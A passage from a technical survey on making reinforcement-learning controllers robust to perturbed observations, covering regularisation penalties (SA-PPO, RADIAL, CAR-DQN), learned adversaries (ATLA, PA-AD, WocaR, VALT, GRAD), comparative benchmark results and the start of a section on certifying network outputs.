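In larger problems, the method finds δ by bisection. The worst case covers more possibilities when δ is larger, so a policy that fails at one δ also fails at every larger one. Each test therefore halves the range that can contain the answer, and ten tests locate it to within 0.001. The algorithms handle problems with tens of thousands of states.

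The difficulty of each test depends on whether the errors may vary with the policy's memory. If they may, the program can set the worst error separately for each memory node, and the test takes polynomial time. If the sensor has one fixed set of error probabilities, the problem is NP-hard, because an error that hurts the policy at one node may help it at another. The paper illustrates this with a rover that checks the size and texture of sand grains before it enters a corridor. The rover can cross sand whose grains are large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose the grains are large and angular, and the rover mistakes them for smooth. If it has judged their size correctly, it enters and is trapped, but if it has also mistaken them for small, it stays out. The easier test allows for more kinds of error, so the δ it finds is also safe for a fixed sensor, though possibly smaller than necessary.

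This guarantee covers different errors than an SA-MDP does. The method assumes that an observation with probability zero in the designer's model remains impossible. If the designer assumed a perfect sensor, every false report has probability zero, so the method would cover no errors and accept any δ. It can show how far a known error rate may drift, but a designer who expects an adversary to send reports the sensor would never produce still has to specify B(s).

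## How can training keep a policy's actions stable under perturbation?

The defences in the previous section require extra computation at every decision. Training a neural network whose actions barely change when its observation moves within B(s) avoids this, because the trained network runs like any other policy.

Exact worst-case dynamic programming can't produce such a network, because it has to visit every state. The simulated robot Humanoid has a state of 376 numbers, so even two possible values for each would give 2³⁷⁶ states. Each change to the policy during training would also need a new evaluation, and the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues changed the Humanoid policy 4,882 times. Finally, a network uses the same parameters for all observations, so dynamic programming can't correct the action for one observation without changing the others, as it could in a table.

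Zhang and colleagues started instead from their bound, which limits the loss under attack to a constant times the largest change in the action probabilities. They add this change to the training loss as a penalty, a technique known as regularisation:

ordinary loss + κ Σₛ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

D measures the difference between two action distributions, and the weight κ sets how much reward the designer will give up for stability. The bound uses the largest change over all states, but the penalty adds up the changes only in states the agent visited during training, so a small penalty doesn't rule out a large change in a state it didn't visit.

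### The penalty for three kinds of policy

Many robot controllers draw each action from a Gaussian distribution. A network computes its mean μ(s), and its covariance Σ is the same in every state. Total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, but it never exceeds √(D_KL/2), where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence is

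D_KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

For a single Gaussian action with fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.2 and an attack moves the mean by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.125, so the total variation distance is at most 0.25 (the exact value is 0.197). SA-PPO adds a penalty on this divergence to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

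For deterministic controllers, total variation distance is the same whether an attack changes the action a little or a lot, so Zhang and colleagues analyze the controller as if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ were added to its action. If an attack moves the action by a small distance d, the total variation distance between the two noisy versions is about d/(σ√(2π)). The published formula is twice as large because the proof leaves out the factor of ½ in the definition of total variation distance, but this only rescales κ. The penalty is thus proportional to the largest d over B(s). SA-DDPG applies this penalty to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for training deterministic controllers.

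An attack on a Q-network either changes its top-ranked action or does nothing. SA-DQN uses the penalty

max { max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [ Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*) ], −c }

where a* is the network's preferred action in the true state and c is a small positive number. Suppose the network values a* at 5.0 and its closest rival at 4.2, but at 4.6 and 4.7 on the worst observation. The attack then changes the action, and the penalty is 0.1. Once a* leads by at least c on every allowed observation, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects training. The action a* is the network's own choice, which may not be the best action in that state.

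### Finding the worst observation

All three penalties contain a maximum over B(s), which a program can't compute exactly for a large network. Gradient search gives a lower bound on this maximum because it may miss the largest change. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing each neuron's response with a simpler region that contains it, so the calculation covers every real output and some impossible ones.

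A policy with one neuron shows the difference. The neuron computes h = max(0, x) from a reading x, and the action is u = 3h − 2x. The true reading is 0.2 and ε is 1, so the adversary can report anything from −0.8 to 1.2. Without an attack, the action is 0.2.

A gradient search needs a random nudge to begin, because the change in action and the gradient of its square are both zero at the true reading. A nudge to the right leads the search to x = 1.2, where u = 1.2 and the change is 1.0. A nudge to the left leads it to stop near x = 0, where u = 0 and the change is 0.2. The largest change is 1.4, at x = −0.8, but to get there from near the true reading, the search would have to pass through readings that barely change the action.

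Interval bound propagation, the relaxation that requires the least computation, keeps only the range of each quantity. Here h lies between 0 and 1.2, and −2x lies between −2.4 and 1.6. Adding the extremes puts u between −2.4 and 5.2, a change of up to 5.0. But u can never be 5.2, because h is 1.2 only when x is 1.2, and −2x is 1.6 only when x is −0.8.

A tighter relaxation preserves the dependence of h on x. On this range, h is at most the linear bound 0.6(x + 0.8), so u is at most 1.44 − 0.2x, which is no more than 1.6 on the same range.

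| Method | Largest change in the action |
|---|---|
| Gradient search, starting to the left | 0.2 |
| Gradient search, starting to the right | 1.0 |
| True maximum | 1.4 |
| Straight-line relaxation | 1.4 |
| Interval bounds | 5.0 |

The straight-line bound is exact for this neuron, but in a deep network small errors usually accumulate from layer to layer. If training makes the upper bound small, the true change at the sampled states is also small, which a small lower bound does not guarantee. But a loose upper bound can penalize a policy for changes that no observation could cause. Zhang and colleagues avoided pure interval bounds because they can make training unstable. Their tighter mixture takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Training an Atari agent took them about 15 hours without a penalty, 40 with gradient search and 50 with convex relaxation.

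### Results from 2020

In early results on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, ordinary PPO's average return fell from 5,271 without an attack to 884 under the strongest of five attacks, while that of SA-PPO with gradient search fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. Zhang and colleagues also tried naive adversarial training, which attacks the observations during training and otherwise leaves the algorithm unchanged. It failed even without an attack at test time, with a return of 234 when they attacked half the training steps and 141 when they attacked all of them.

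That failure doesn't rule out adversarial training in general, because the training attack searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value, V(ŝ). Such an observation resembles a bad situation, but the action the agent takes in response may still be good in the true state. The next section covers adversaries that learn to cause real losses.

Humanoid also gave the most favourable result of the three robots tested with PPO. Under attack, the average reward of the most robust SA-PPO agents fell from 4,912 to 2,468 on the two-legged Walker2d and from 3,523 to 1,403 on the one-legged Hopper, though ordinary PPO did worse on both.

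Neither way of handling the maximum was better on every task. On Humanoid, convex relaxation fell to 4,690 under attack, well below gradient search. On the Atari game RoadRunner, where the attack changed each pixel by at most 1/255, convex relaxation scored 44,732 and gradient search 20,402. Li and colleagues later found a similar gap on Atari games with their own training loss, which they attribute to gradient search giving only a lower bound on the loss.

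### Penalising only harmful changes

SA-PPO penalises every change in the action probabilities, even one that makes a good action more likely. RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), instead evaluates the training loss under the worst case. They demonstrated it on deep Q-learning and on PPO and A3C, which both train a policy directly.

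For PPO, the method first uses convex relaxation to compute a lower and an upper bound on each action's probability over B(s). It then chooses between the bounds using the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. The loss uses the lower bound for better-than-average actions and the upper bound for worse-than-average ones. For example, if a better-than-average action has a probability of 0.8 that an attack can move anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the loss is computed with 0.6, and the possible rise to 0.9 doesn't affect it.

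*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) describes two ways to train Q-networks. The first minimises a strict upper bound on the ordinary loss under attack, and the second minimises a weighted overlap between the ranges that the Q-values of different actions can take. If the ranges don't overlap, no allowed observation can change which action ranks first. The second method worked better in practice, although it gives up the strict bound on the loss.

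### Networks that cannot change quickly

The network's architecture can also limit how much its action scores change when an observation is perturbed, so training doesn't have to search for bad observations. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. This means that if each number in the observation changes by at most ε, each action score also changes by at most ε.

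Each unit in this network adds an adjustable bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum with fixed positive weights that add up to at most 1. None of these steps can increase the largest difference between corresponding values in two sets of inputs, so stacking layers of these units can't increase it either.

The scores alone then determine how large an attack the action can withstand. An attack of size ε can lower the top score by at most ε and raise the second by at most ε, so the action stays the same as long as the gap between them exceeds 2ε. Scores of 0.50 and 0.44 have a gap of 0.06, so the action can't change if every pixel moves by less than 0.03, or about 7.6/255.

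Lipschitz networks are hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning. Each layer's output is biased at first, and removing the bias requires a stable average of the inputs, but the inputs shift as the agent learns. Nie and colleagues therefore train a standard network first, record its actions in 100,000 game frames, and teach the Lipschitz network to copy them. A second loss widens the gap between action scores, but only where the copy already agrees with the original. On RoadRunner, the copy scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 when a ten-step gradient attack changed pixels by up to 5/255. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 31,545 under that attack.

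Without an attack, the copy did slightly worse than the original on MountainCar and LunarLander, two standard control tasks. Nie and colleagues suggest that the gap-widening loss makes the policy smoother than the task requires.

### Average error and maximum error

Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of ordinary Q-networks to standard training, which reduces the average error of the learned Q-values. That average can be small even when errors are large for rare observations that an adversary can choose.

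Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and in every state action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 0. The learned values are correct except in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each one millionth wide, where the learned value of action 2 is 2. These intervals cover one ten-thousandth of the states, so the average error for action 2 is only 0.0002. Without an attack, the agent almost always acts correctly. But every state lies within 0.01 of such an interval, so an adversary that can shift the observed state by up to 0.01 can always make the agent take the wrong action.

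If action 1's true value exceeds the alternative's by 1 in every state, and no learned value is wrong by as much as 0.5, action 1 ranks first everywhere and a perturbation cannot change the agent's choice. Li and colleagues studied a decision problem with one boundary where the best action changes. They proved that nearly every state can still be open to attack when the average error in the Q-values is arbitrarily small. With a maximum error of δ, the vulnerable states have a total length of 2ε plus a term proportional to δ, where ε is the perturbation bound. The 2ε is the width of the band around the boundary where even perfect Q-values leave the agent exposed.

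Their method CAR-DQN trains a Q-network with the loss

max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} | r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′,a′) − Q(ŝ,a) |

where r is the reward the agent received and s′ is the true next state. The Q-value of every allowed observation thus has to match a target computed from what really happened. In each batch of training data, transitions with larger errors get more weight. A coefficient λ controls how much more: at λ = 0 only the largest error counts, and as λ grows the weights become equal. CAR-PPO applies the same weighting to PPO's loss, with the worst observation in place of the true one.

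In the main experiment, ordinary training on the average error gave a score of 43,795 on RoadRunner without an attack and 0 under a gradient attack. Training on the squared error gave 30,620 and 0, and CAR-DQN gave 49,500 and 48,230. The other games mostly followed the same pattern, although on Freeway training on the squared error gave about 22 points with or without the attack.

This comparison changes two things at once, because only CAR-DQN searches B(s) for the worst observation. Another of their experiments separates the two. With the search in place and all transitions weighted equally, the agent scored 40,890 on RoadRunner without an attack and 36,760 under attack, and it stayed robust on the other three games. With weight only on the largest error, it scored about 25,000 in both cases. Most of the protection therefore comes from searching for the worst perturbation of each state,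 and emphasizing the worst states adds a smaller improvement.

CAR-PPO did well on simulated robots, but its performance depends heavily on λ. On Walker2d, CAR-PPO with λ = 100 had a return of 4,303 under the worst of six attacks, compared with 997 for SA-PPO. With the same gradient method, CAR-PPO's worst return was only 1,098 at λ = 10 and 1,362 at λ = 1,000.

### Stability as a constraint

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues showed that these penalties bound the same quantity, the difference between a policy's clean return J(π) and its return under the worst attack, J(π_wc). For SA-PPO, this is the earlier bound with the average total variation distance over visited states. For RADIAL, they proved

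J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −E[A(s,a)]/(1 − γ) + α E[D_TV]

Here A is the advantage, the actions in the first term come from the attacked policy, and α is a constant that depends on the largest advantage. The first term, RADIAL's objective, measures how much worse the attacked actions are in the states the policy normally visits. An attack also leads the agent to different states, and the second term, SA-PPO's penalty, limits the harm from that. This explains why adding the SA penalty to RADIAL usually helps.

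A fixed weight κ is hard to choose, so Andam and colleagues let the training program adjust it. The designer sets a tolerance η, such as 20% of the clean return. If the bound on the loss exceeds this tolerance, κ rises; otherwise it falls. This is the standard Lagrangian method for constrained optimisation, and ordinary regularisation is the special case in which κ never changes. Andam and colleagues call their two main versions RaC-SA and RaC-Radial.

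They tested each method on each robot against 2,328 attackers from three families, far more than in earlier studies. The table shows the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any family.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
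| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| RADIAL with SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

The SA penalty on its own protects much less on Walker2d here than it seemed to in 2020. Stronger attacks explain only part of the difference, because this agent was newly trained and also did worse against a type of attack used in the 2020 tests. A learned weight helped greatly on Walker2d, but every method lost at least 43% of its return on Hopper. Each result comes from a single agent, selected partly for how it performed against these same attacks, so new attackers might do more damage.

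The tolerance is not a guarantee either. To keep training stable, Andam and colleagues drop some terms from the bound and estimate its constants from the states visited. The RaC-SA agent on Walker2d trained with a tolerance of 10%, yet it lost 33% under attack. The one on HalfCheetah trained with a tolerance of 50% and lost 4%. (The constraint applies to discounted returns and the test results are totals per episode, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.)

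### When the right action has to change

A perfectly stable policy can still act badly. In the three-state ring, a policy that always stays has a penalty of zero but earns no reward when it starts in S1.

On Freeway, a game about crossing a road, SA-DQN with convex relaxation scored 30 both with and without an attack, and Zhang and colleagues could prove that no allowed perturbation would have changed any of its actions during the test. An ordinary Q-network scored 34 without an attack. SA-DQN with gradient search scored 33.9 without an attack but only 23.7 with one.

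Keeping actions stable harms performance most near a decision boundary, where the right action changes abruptly. Suppose a car is heading towards a post. It should steer fully left (a command of −1) if it is left of the post's centre line and fully right (a command of 1) if it is right of it. Its position reading can be wrong by 0.05 metres, and the designer allows the command to change by at most 0.1 within that error. The command therefore needs at least a metre of sideways distance to go from −1 to 1. The sensor error leaves the correct side in doubt only within 5 centimetres of the centre line, where either full turn would avoid the post. But the stable controller drives straight into the post from the centre line and steers too weakly up to half a metre away on each side.

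Li and colleagues argue that other regularisers can teach suboptimal actions because their penalties conflict with the ordinary training objective. They cite clean scores that fell during training, such as SA-DQN's on the game BankHeist. Their own loss avoids the conflict when all the true states behind an observation have similar values, but it may not near a boundary where these values differ sharply. For example, if two true states can produce the same observation, and an action is worth 0 in one and 100 in the other, any single Q-value will be off by at least 50 for one of them.

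However, smoothing sometimes improves clean performance. With DDPG on Walker2d, the penalty raised the median agent's clean return from 1,870 to 4,540. Nie and colleagues suggest that good policies for most tasks are smooth, and that ordinary training leaves irregularities that don't improve performance. A moderate penalty can remove these, while a heavier one also suppresses changes in action that the task requires.

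Andam and colleagues trained RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah with three tolerances. Under one type of learned attack, the agent's return was 3,769 with a tolerance of 50%, 4,680 with 20% and only 888 with 10%. The strictest tolerance gave the lowest return even under attack, though it may have done so by making training fail.

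## How can training use worst-case values or learned adversaries?

A penalty on changes in the action does not depend on where the changed action leads. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog a small steering error there is fatal. Steadier steering helps a little, but taking the wide bridge is better. The agent can learn this only if its training accounts for the harm an attack does over the rest of the run.

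Zhang and colleagues tried heavier weights on SA-PPO's penalty for the one-legged robot Hopper, but none protected the agent as well as training against a learned adversary. The largest weight reduced the return without an attack to 1,436, compared with 3,705 for their standard SA-PPO agent.

### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

The worst adversary for a fixed policy solves an ordinary MDP, so a second neural network can learn to attack by reinforcement learning. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds on this:

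1. Freeze the agent. In each true state, the adversary's network outputs a shift, and the program clips the shifted observation to B(s). The agent acts on it, and the adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
2. Update the adversary after a batch of such steps.
3. Freeze the adversary, collect a batch of the agent's experience under attack, and update the agent.
4. Return to step 1.

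The adversary plans ahead, and it doesn't need the gradients of the agent's network because it treats the agent as part of its environment. On the four-legged robot Ant, an ordinary PPO agent had a return of 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268 by making the robot stop, while the learned adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

Step 3 is hard because an agent facing a fixed adversary is in a POMDP and generally needs memory. For the small grid with traps described earlier, Zhang and colleagues gave the fixed adversary to a POMDP solver, which found a controller with eight memory states that earned nearly the full reward. For the robots, they used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from past observations.

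On Ant, ATLA without memory kept a return of only 33 under the strongest of six types of attack. Adding the LSTM raised this to 716, and adding the SA penalty as well raised it to 3,765, while SA-PPO kept 2,511. The full combination was the most robust on all four robots tested. Without memory and the penalty, ATLA did worse than SA-PPO on all four. (The paper's text reports the opposite for Hopper and Walker2d, but its own table gives these results.)

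The alternation can also go round in circles. Suppose that in the three-state ring each side switches in turn to its best response:

| Agent's policy | Adversary's best response | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Move on S1, stay on S2 and S3 | Show S2 in state S1, and S1 in the other two | 0 |
| Move on S2, stay on S1 and S3 | Show S1 in state S1, and S2 in the other two | 0 |

Each policy earns 100 against the adversary in the other row, so the agent switches between the two policies forever. It earns 100 against the adversary it has just trained on, but its worst-case value stays at 0. ATLA makes small updates to randomised policies, so it does not necessarily cycle like this, but Zhang and colleagues do not prove that it converges.

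### Searching over actions instead of observations

ATLA's adversary has to choose a value for every number in the observation. Ant has 111 of these but only 8 motor commands. An Atari game has thousands of pixels and at most 18 actions. Since a false observation affects the run only through the agent's action, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, let the adversary learn in the smaller space. (This is a different group from the Sun and Zheng of the belief-set method.)

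The PA-AD attack divides the work between two programs. The "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent's policy, for example towards turning left. The "actor" uses a search, with no learning, to find the observation in B(s) that pushes the policy furthest in that direction.

Sun and colleagues proved that some optimal attack always lies at the outer limit of the budget. This is because, when the action probabilities in one state change along a straight line, the policy's value either rises or falls all the way, so the lowest value is at one end. The director therefore has to learn only the direction, although its choice must still take the future into account.

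The guarantee assumes that the actor finds the outer limit exactly, but a search through a large network may not do so. PA-AD also needs access to the agent's network, whereas ATLA's adversary only has to run the agent. The PA-ATLA training method uses the PA-AD adversary in ATLA's alternating scheme.

### A critic for the worst case

Both kinds of adversary need extra runs of the environment to learn from. WocaR, the method that Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) presented in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimates the damage from the agent's own experience instead. For a deterministic policy π, let A(s) be the set of actions that the adversary can induce in state s, that is, all actions π(ŝ) for ŝ in B(s). The worst-case action value then satisfies

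Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) min_{a′ ∈ A(s′)} Q(s′,a′)

This is the earlier operator for a fixed policy, written for action values. Liang and colleagues proved that it is a contraction and that its fixed point is the exact return from taking action a in state s and facing the worst attack from the next step on. A second value network, the worst-case critic, learns Q from recorded steps. This doesn't require carrying out any attacks, because the adversary enters only through the minimum.

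The value is exact only if A(s) is exact. For a large network, WocaR uses convex relaxation, which gives a set that contains every inducible action and possibly others. Adding actions to the set cannot raise the minimum, so the fixed point becomes a lower bound on the worst-case value. For example, the interval bounds for the one-neuron policy in the previous section include an action of 5, which no allowed reading can produce. If that action would tip a robot over, the bound would reflect a fall that cannot happen.

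In practice the critic's output is not a guaranteed bound either, because the critic is a network that only approximates the solution. For continuous actions, the program searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, and if the search misses the lowest value, the estimate is too high.

WocaR trains the policy to prefer actions with high worst-case values as well as high ordinary ones. It also penalises changes in the action, as SA-PPO does, but more heavily in states where the choice of action matters most. The ring shows why the critic alone would not be enough. Take the policy that always stays. No false observation changes its action, so the critic's values are exact:

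| True state | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 100 |
| S2 | 100 | 99 |
| S3 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that picks the best action for each true state would now move on S1 and stay on S2 and S3. But this policy has a worst-case value of 0 everywhere, while always staying guarantees 100 from S2 and S3. The critic evaluates the old policy correctly, but it doesn't account for how the adversary can exploit a new response to S1 in the other two states. A penalty on changes in the action discourages this mistake, because the new policy responds differently to observations that the adversary can swap.

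On Walker2d, WocaR achieved 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training data and half the time. The WocaR agent lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting to its own adversary.

### Reusing old experience

ATLA and its variants learn only from fresh experience, because the adversary needs data from the current agent, which keeps changing. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) also learn from old experience and usually need far fewer steps. In 2025, Nakanishi and colleagues adapted SAC to observation attacks with a method called virtual alternative training (VALT).

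VALT needs no separate learning process for the adversary, because one value function can serve both sides, as noted earlier. The agent's own critic ranks the false observations. Let V(s,ŝ) be the critic's estimate of the return when the true state is s and the agent acts on ŝ. In one version of VALT, the adversary shows ŝ with a probability proportional to

p(ŝ|s) exp(−V(s,ŝ)/τ)

where p is a reference distribution, uniform over B(s), and τ controls how aggressive the adversary is. Suppose it can choose between two observations, worth 90 and 100 to the agent. With τ = 10, it shows the more harmful one 73% of the time. With τ = 1 it almost always does, and with τ = 100 it does so only 52% of the time. The second version of VALT mixes the worst observation found by gradient search with uniform noise. Nakanishi and colleagues proved that both versions have a contracting evaluation operator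 for a fixed policy.

On the two-legged robot HalfCheetah, the better version of VALT kept a return of at least 4,647 under eight attacks after a million training steps, while ATLA kept 3,504 after ten million. Part of the advantage comes from SAC itself, since undefended SAC kept 2,979 on Hopper and undefended PPO kept 871. On Walker2d, VALT kept 4,981, slightly less than the 5,180 for SAC with only the SA penalty. On Ant, it kept 2,757, compared with 3,196 for PPO with the SA penalty.

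### How strong should the training attack be?

When every observation was attacked during training on Ant, one version of VALT became too pessimistic and failed. In general, a very strong attack can leave the agent with no reward to learn from, while it learns little from a weak one. The right strength may also vary within a single run. An agent in an open field can recover from almost any false reading, but on a narrow bridge the same error may make the task impossible.

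Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore vary the attack with the agent's situation. They allow an attack only if a policy adapted to it could still earn

worst + α (clean − worst)

Here "clean" is the best return without an attack, "worst" is the best return under the strongest attack, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If these returns are 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, an attack is allowed only if the agent can still achieve a return of at least 68 under it.

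A network predicts the return for each attack size. At every step, the program tests 40 sizes, finds the largest that keeps the predicted return above a threshold, and draws the actual size at random, usually below this limit. Since the best adapted policy is unknown, the predictions use a slowly updated copy of the agent in its place.

The choice of α also determines when the agent should take a safer route, which is roughly when the worst-case gain exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss without an attack. For α = 0.6, this factor is 1.5. If the strongest attack could destroy all reward everywhere, no route would be safer than any other in the worst case. The agent could then learn to recover from false readings, but not to avoid dangerous places.

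Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting from a trained SAC agent and using a gradient attack with an ℓ2 budget. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Drawing the strength at random gave broader protection, but α = 0.6 did better than that, both with and without an attack. They used one robot and three random seeds, and did not test these agents against learned adversaries.

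### Errors that persist

Real errors often last for several steps, as when a steady wind pushes a sensor to one side. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) keep the usual budget ε and also limit the error's change from one step to the next to ε̄. In most of their tests, ε̄ is a fifth of ε. A GPS error of up to one metre would then need at least ten steps to swing from one metre too far west to one metre too far east.

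Every attack that satisfies both limits also satisfies the first, so adding the second limit cannot make the true worst case more damaging. But in experiments by Liang and colleagues, adding it sometimes made a learned adversary more damaging, which they attribute to the smaller search space. When that happens, the adversary without the second limit has failed to find the worst attack. Liang and colleagues also found that a WocaR agent tended to fall to one side when the errors persisted.

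Their training method, GRAD, keeps a growing set of agents and a growing set of adversaries:

1. Measure the average return for every pairing of an agent with an adversary.
2. Find an equilibrium of this table, that is, a probability for each agent and each adversary such that neither side gains by changing its own probabilities.
3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn from their mix, and a new adversary against agents drawn from theirs. Add both to the sets and repeat.

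Keeping the old opponents prevents the cycle in the ring, where one policy moves on S1 and the other on S2. Each policy earns 100 against one adversary and 0 against the other. The equilibrium uses each policy half the time, for an average of 50. But an adversary that always shows S3 makes both policies stay, so they earn nothing from S1. GRAD can find this adversary in step 3 and then train a new policy against a mix that includes it.

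Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium for runs of fixed length with a fixed number of discrete actions. Convergence can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, and the proof doesn't cover their experiments, which used five simulated robots with continuous actions. In those experiments, GRAD was more robust than earlier methods to attacks with and without the second limit.

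*TCRL* extends the idea to agents that must keep a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, below a threshold. It trains a critic like WocaR's, but to estimate the highest cost the adversary can cause. The critic's set of inducible actions doesn't depend on the previous error, so in theory its value also covers errors that change freely between steps. However, the printed training target takes the lowest cost over these actions, while the definition takes the highest. Unless this is a misprint, the critic would learn to underestimate the worst-case cost.

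### Four methods against the same attack

Papers usually test their own methods with their own settings, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (November 2026), Chen, Liu and Katz trained four kinds of agent with the same network size and number of steps, and attacked them all with PA-AD. The table gives the discounted return (γ = 0.99) on Walker2d, averaged over four random seeds.

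| ℓ∞ budget | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 278.5 | 298.3 | 276.7 | 287.9 |
| 0.05 | 228.2 | 297.3 | 227.7 | 285.0 |
| 0.10 | 139.5 | 275.3 | 151.0 | 245.6 |
| 0.15 | 116.2 | 248.0 | 111.6 | 152.7 |
| 0.20 | 73.2 | 169.4 | 85.2 | 148.9 |

On Walker2d, at a budget of 0.10, twice the usual one for this robot, PPO lost 50% of its return, ATLA 45%, WocaR 15% and SA-PPO 8%. The gap between SA-PPO and WocaR is smaller than the reported spread of either result, but both did clearly better than ATLA. The four methods ranked in the same order on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

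This doesn't settle whether learned adversaries are worth training against. Chen and colleagues trained ATLA for two million steps, while Nakanishi and colleagues gave it ten million on the same robot. Chen and colleagues also left out the agent's memory, which had helped ATLA considerably in 2021, and switched off reward normalisation, which the original programs use for all these methods.

Discounting also gives late failures little weight. If a robot earns the same reward at every step and falls 300 steps into an episode that can last 1,000, it loses only about 5% of its discounted return. These results therefore mostly measure how well an agent walks in the first few hundred steps.

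### Why a score under attack is only an upper bound

A test covers only some of the allowed adversaries, so the lowest score is at or above the worst-case value, apart from sampling error due to the limited number of runs averaged for each score. A high score can mean that the agent is robust or that the attack was weak.

Some results show that a search missed the worst case. When Chen and colleagues used PA-AD to attack the WocaR agents on HalfCheetah, the return was 324.8 with a budget of 0.05 and 328.4 with 0.10. The larger budget allows every attack that the smaller one does, so the true worst-case return cannot be higher. On Hopper, the SA-PPO agents averaged 260.4 under PA-AD at 0.10 and 256.4 without an attack, even though the adversary could have matched the lower figure by leaving the observations unchanged. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but PA-AD did not find a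 more damaging attack with the larger budget on HalfCheetah, or one that did more damage than no attack on Hopper.

Differences are larger when researchers attack the same agent with stronger methods. The next table compares each agent's lowest return under heuristic attacks, which follow a preset rule such as changing the action as much as possible, with its lowest return under adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues (2021) and the others from Nakanishi and colleagues (2025).

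| Agent | Robot | No attack | Heuristic attacks | Learned adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| SA-PPO | Ant | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| SA-PPO | Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| PPO with SA penalty | Walker2d | 4,323 | 4,097 | 281 |
| ATLA with SA penalty | Ant | 5,433 | 3,825 | 2,408 |
| WocaR | Ant | 5,501 | 4,496 | −637 |

In 2020, the SA penalty seemed to protect Walker2d agents fairly well. A 2021 adversary lowered such an agent's score by another 760 points, and in 2025 a newly trained agent lost almost all of its score. The agent trained with the SA penalty in Andam and colleagues' tests collapsed similarly.

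The collapse in 2025 came from training existing attack designs with a different algorithm. Two adversary designs trained with PPO left that agent with a return of at least 3,967, but the same designs trained with SAC reduced it to less than 300. A test that used only PPO adversaries would have missed the weakness. The advantage was reversed on Hopper, where adversaries trained with PPO reduced an undefended PPO agent's return to 871, while those trained with SAC left it above 2,600.

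## What can be proved about a trained controller?

Testing a controller with attacks gives only an upper bound on its worst-case return. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation in a stated set, including untested ones. The table lists four claims that a certificate can establish, with examples for the car with a GPS error.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| The action at one state does not change | At 5 metres, the car drives straight ahead on every allowed reading |
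| The action at one state changes by at most a stated amount | At 5 metres, no allowed reading turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees |
| The return of a whole run is at least a stated number | The drive earns at least 80 under every allowed attack |
| The system never enters an unsafe set | The car never touches the wall |

A proof that an action stays the same also bounds its change, at zero. Both kinds of proof concern a single state, so neither covers the rest of the run. If every action on a run is fixed, the whole run is fixed too, and its return and safety are the same as without an attack. We can't draw the same conclusion when the change in each action is only bounded, unless we also know how the system responds to slightly different actions.

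Neither a guaranteed return nor a guarantee of safety implies the other. A car that earns 1 per step for 999 steps and then crashes has a total reward of 999, while a parked car is safe but earns nothing. A return guarantee rules out crashes only if it holds for every run, not just on average, and the penalty for a crash is large enough to put any run with a crash below the guaranteed return.

A proof can also guarantee a controller's return even when perturbations change its actions. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of Pong, where moving the paddle the wrong way matters much less when the ball is far away.

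### Bounding the output of a network

To prove that an action is fixed, a program has to bound the network's output over infinitely many observations. Take a network that receives two readings, x₁ and x₂, and scores two actions:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

brake = h₁ − h₂ and coast = h₂ + 0.7

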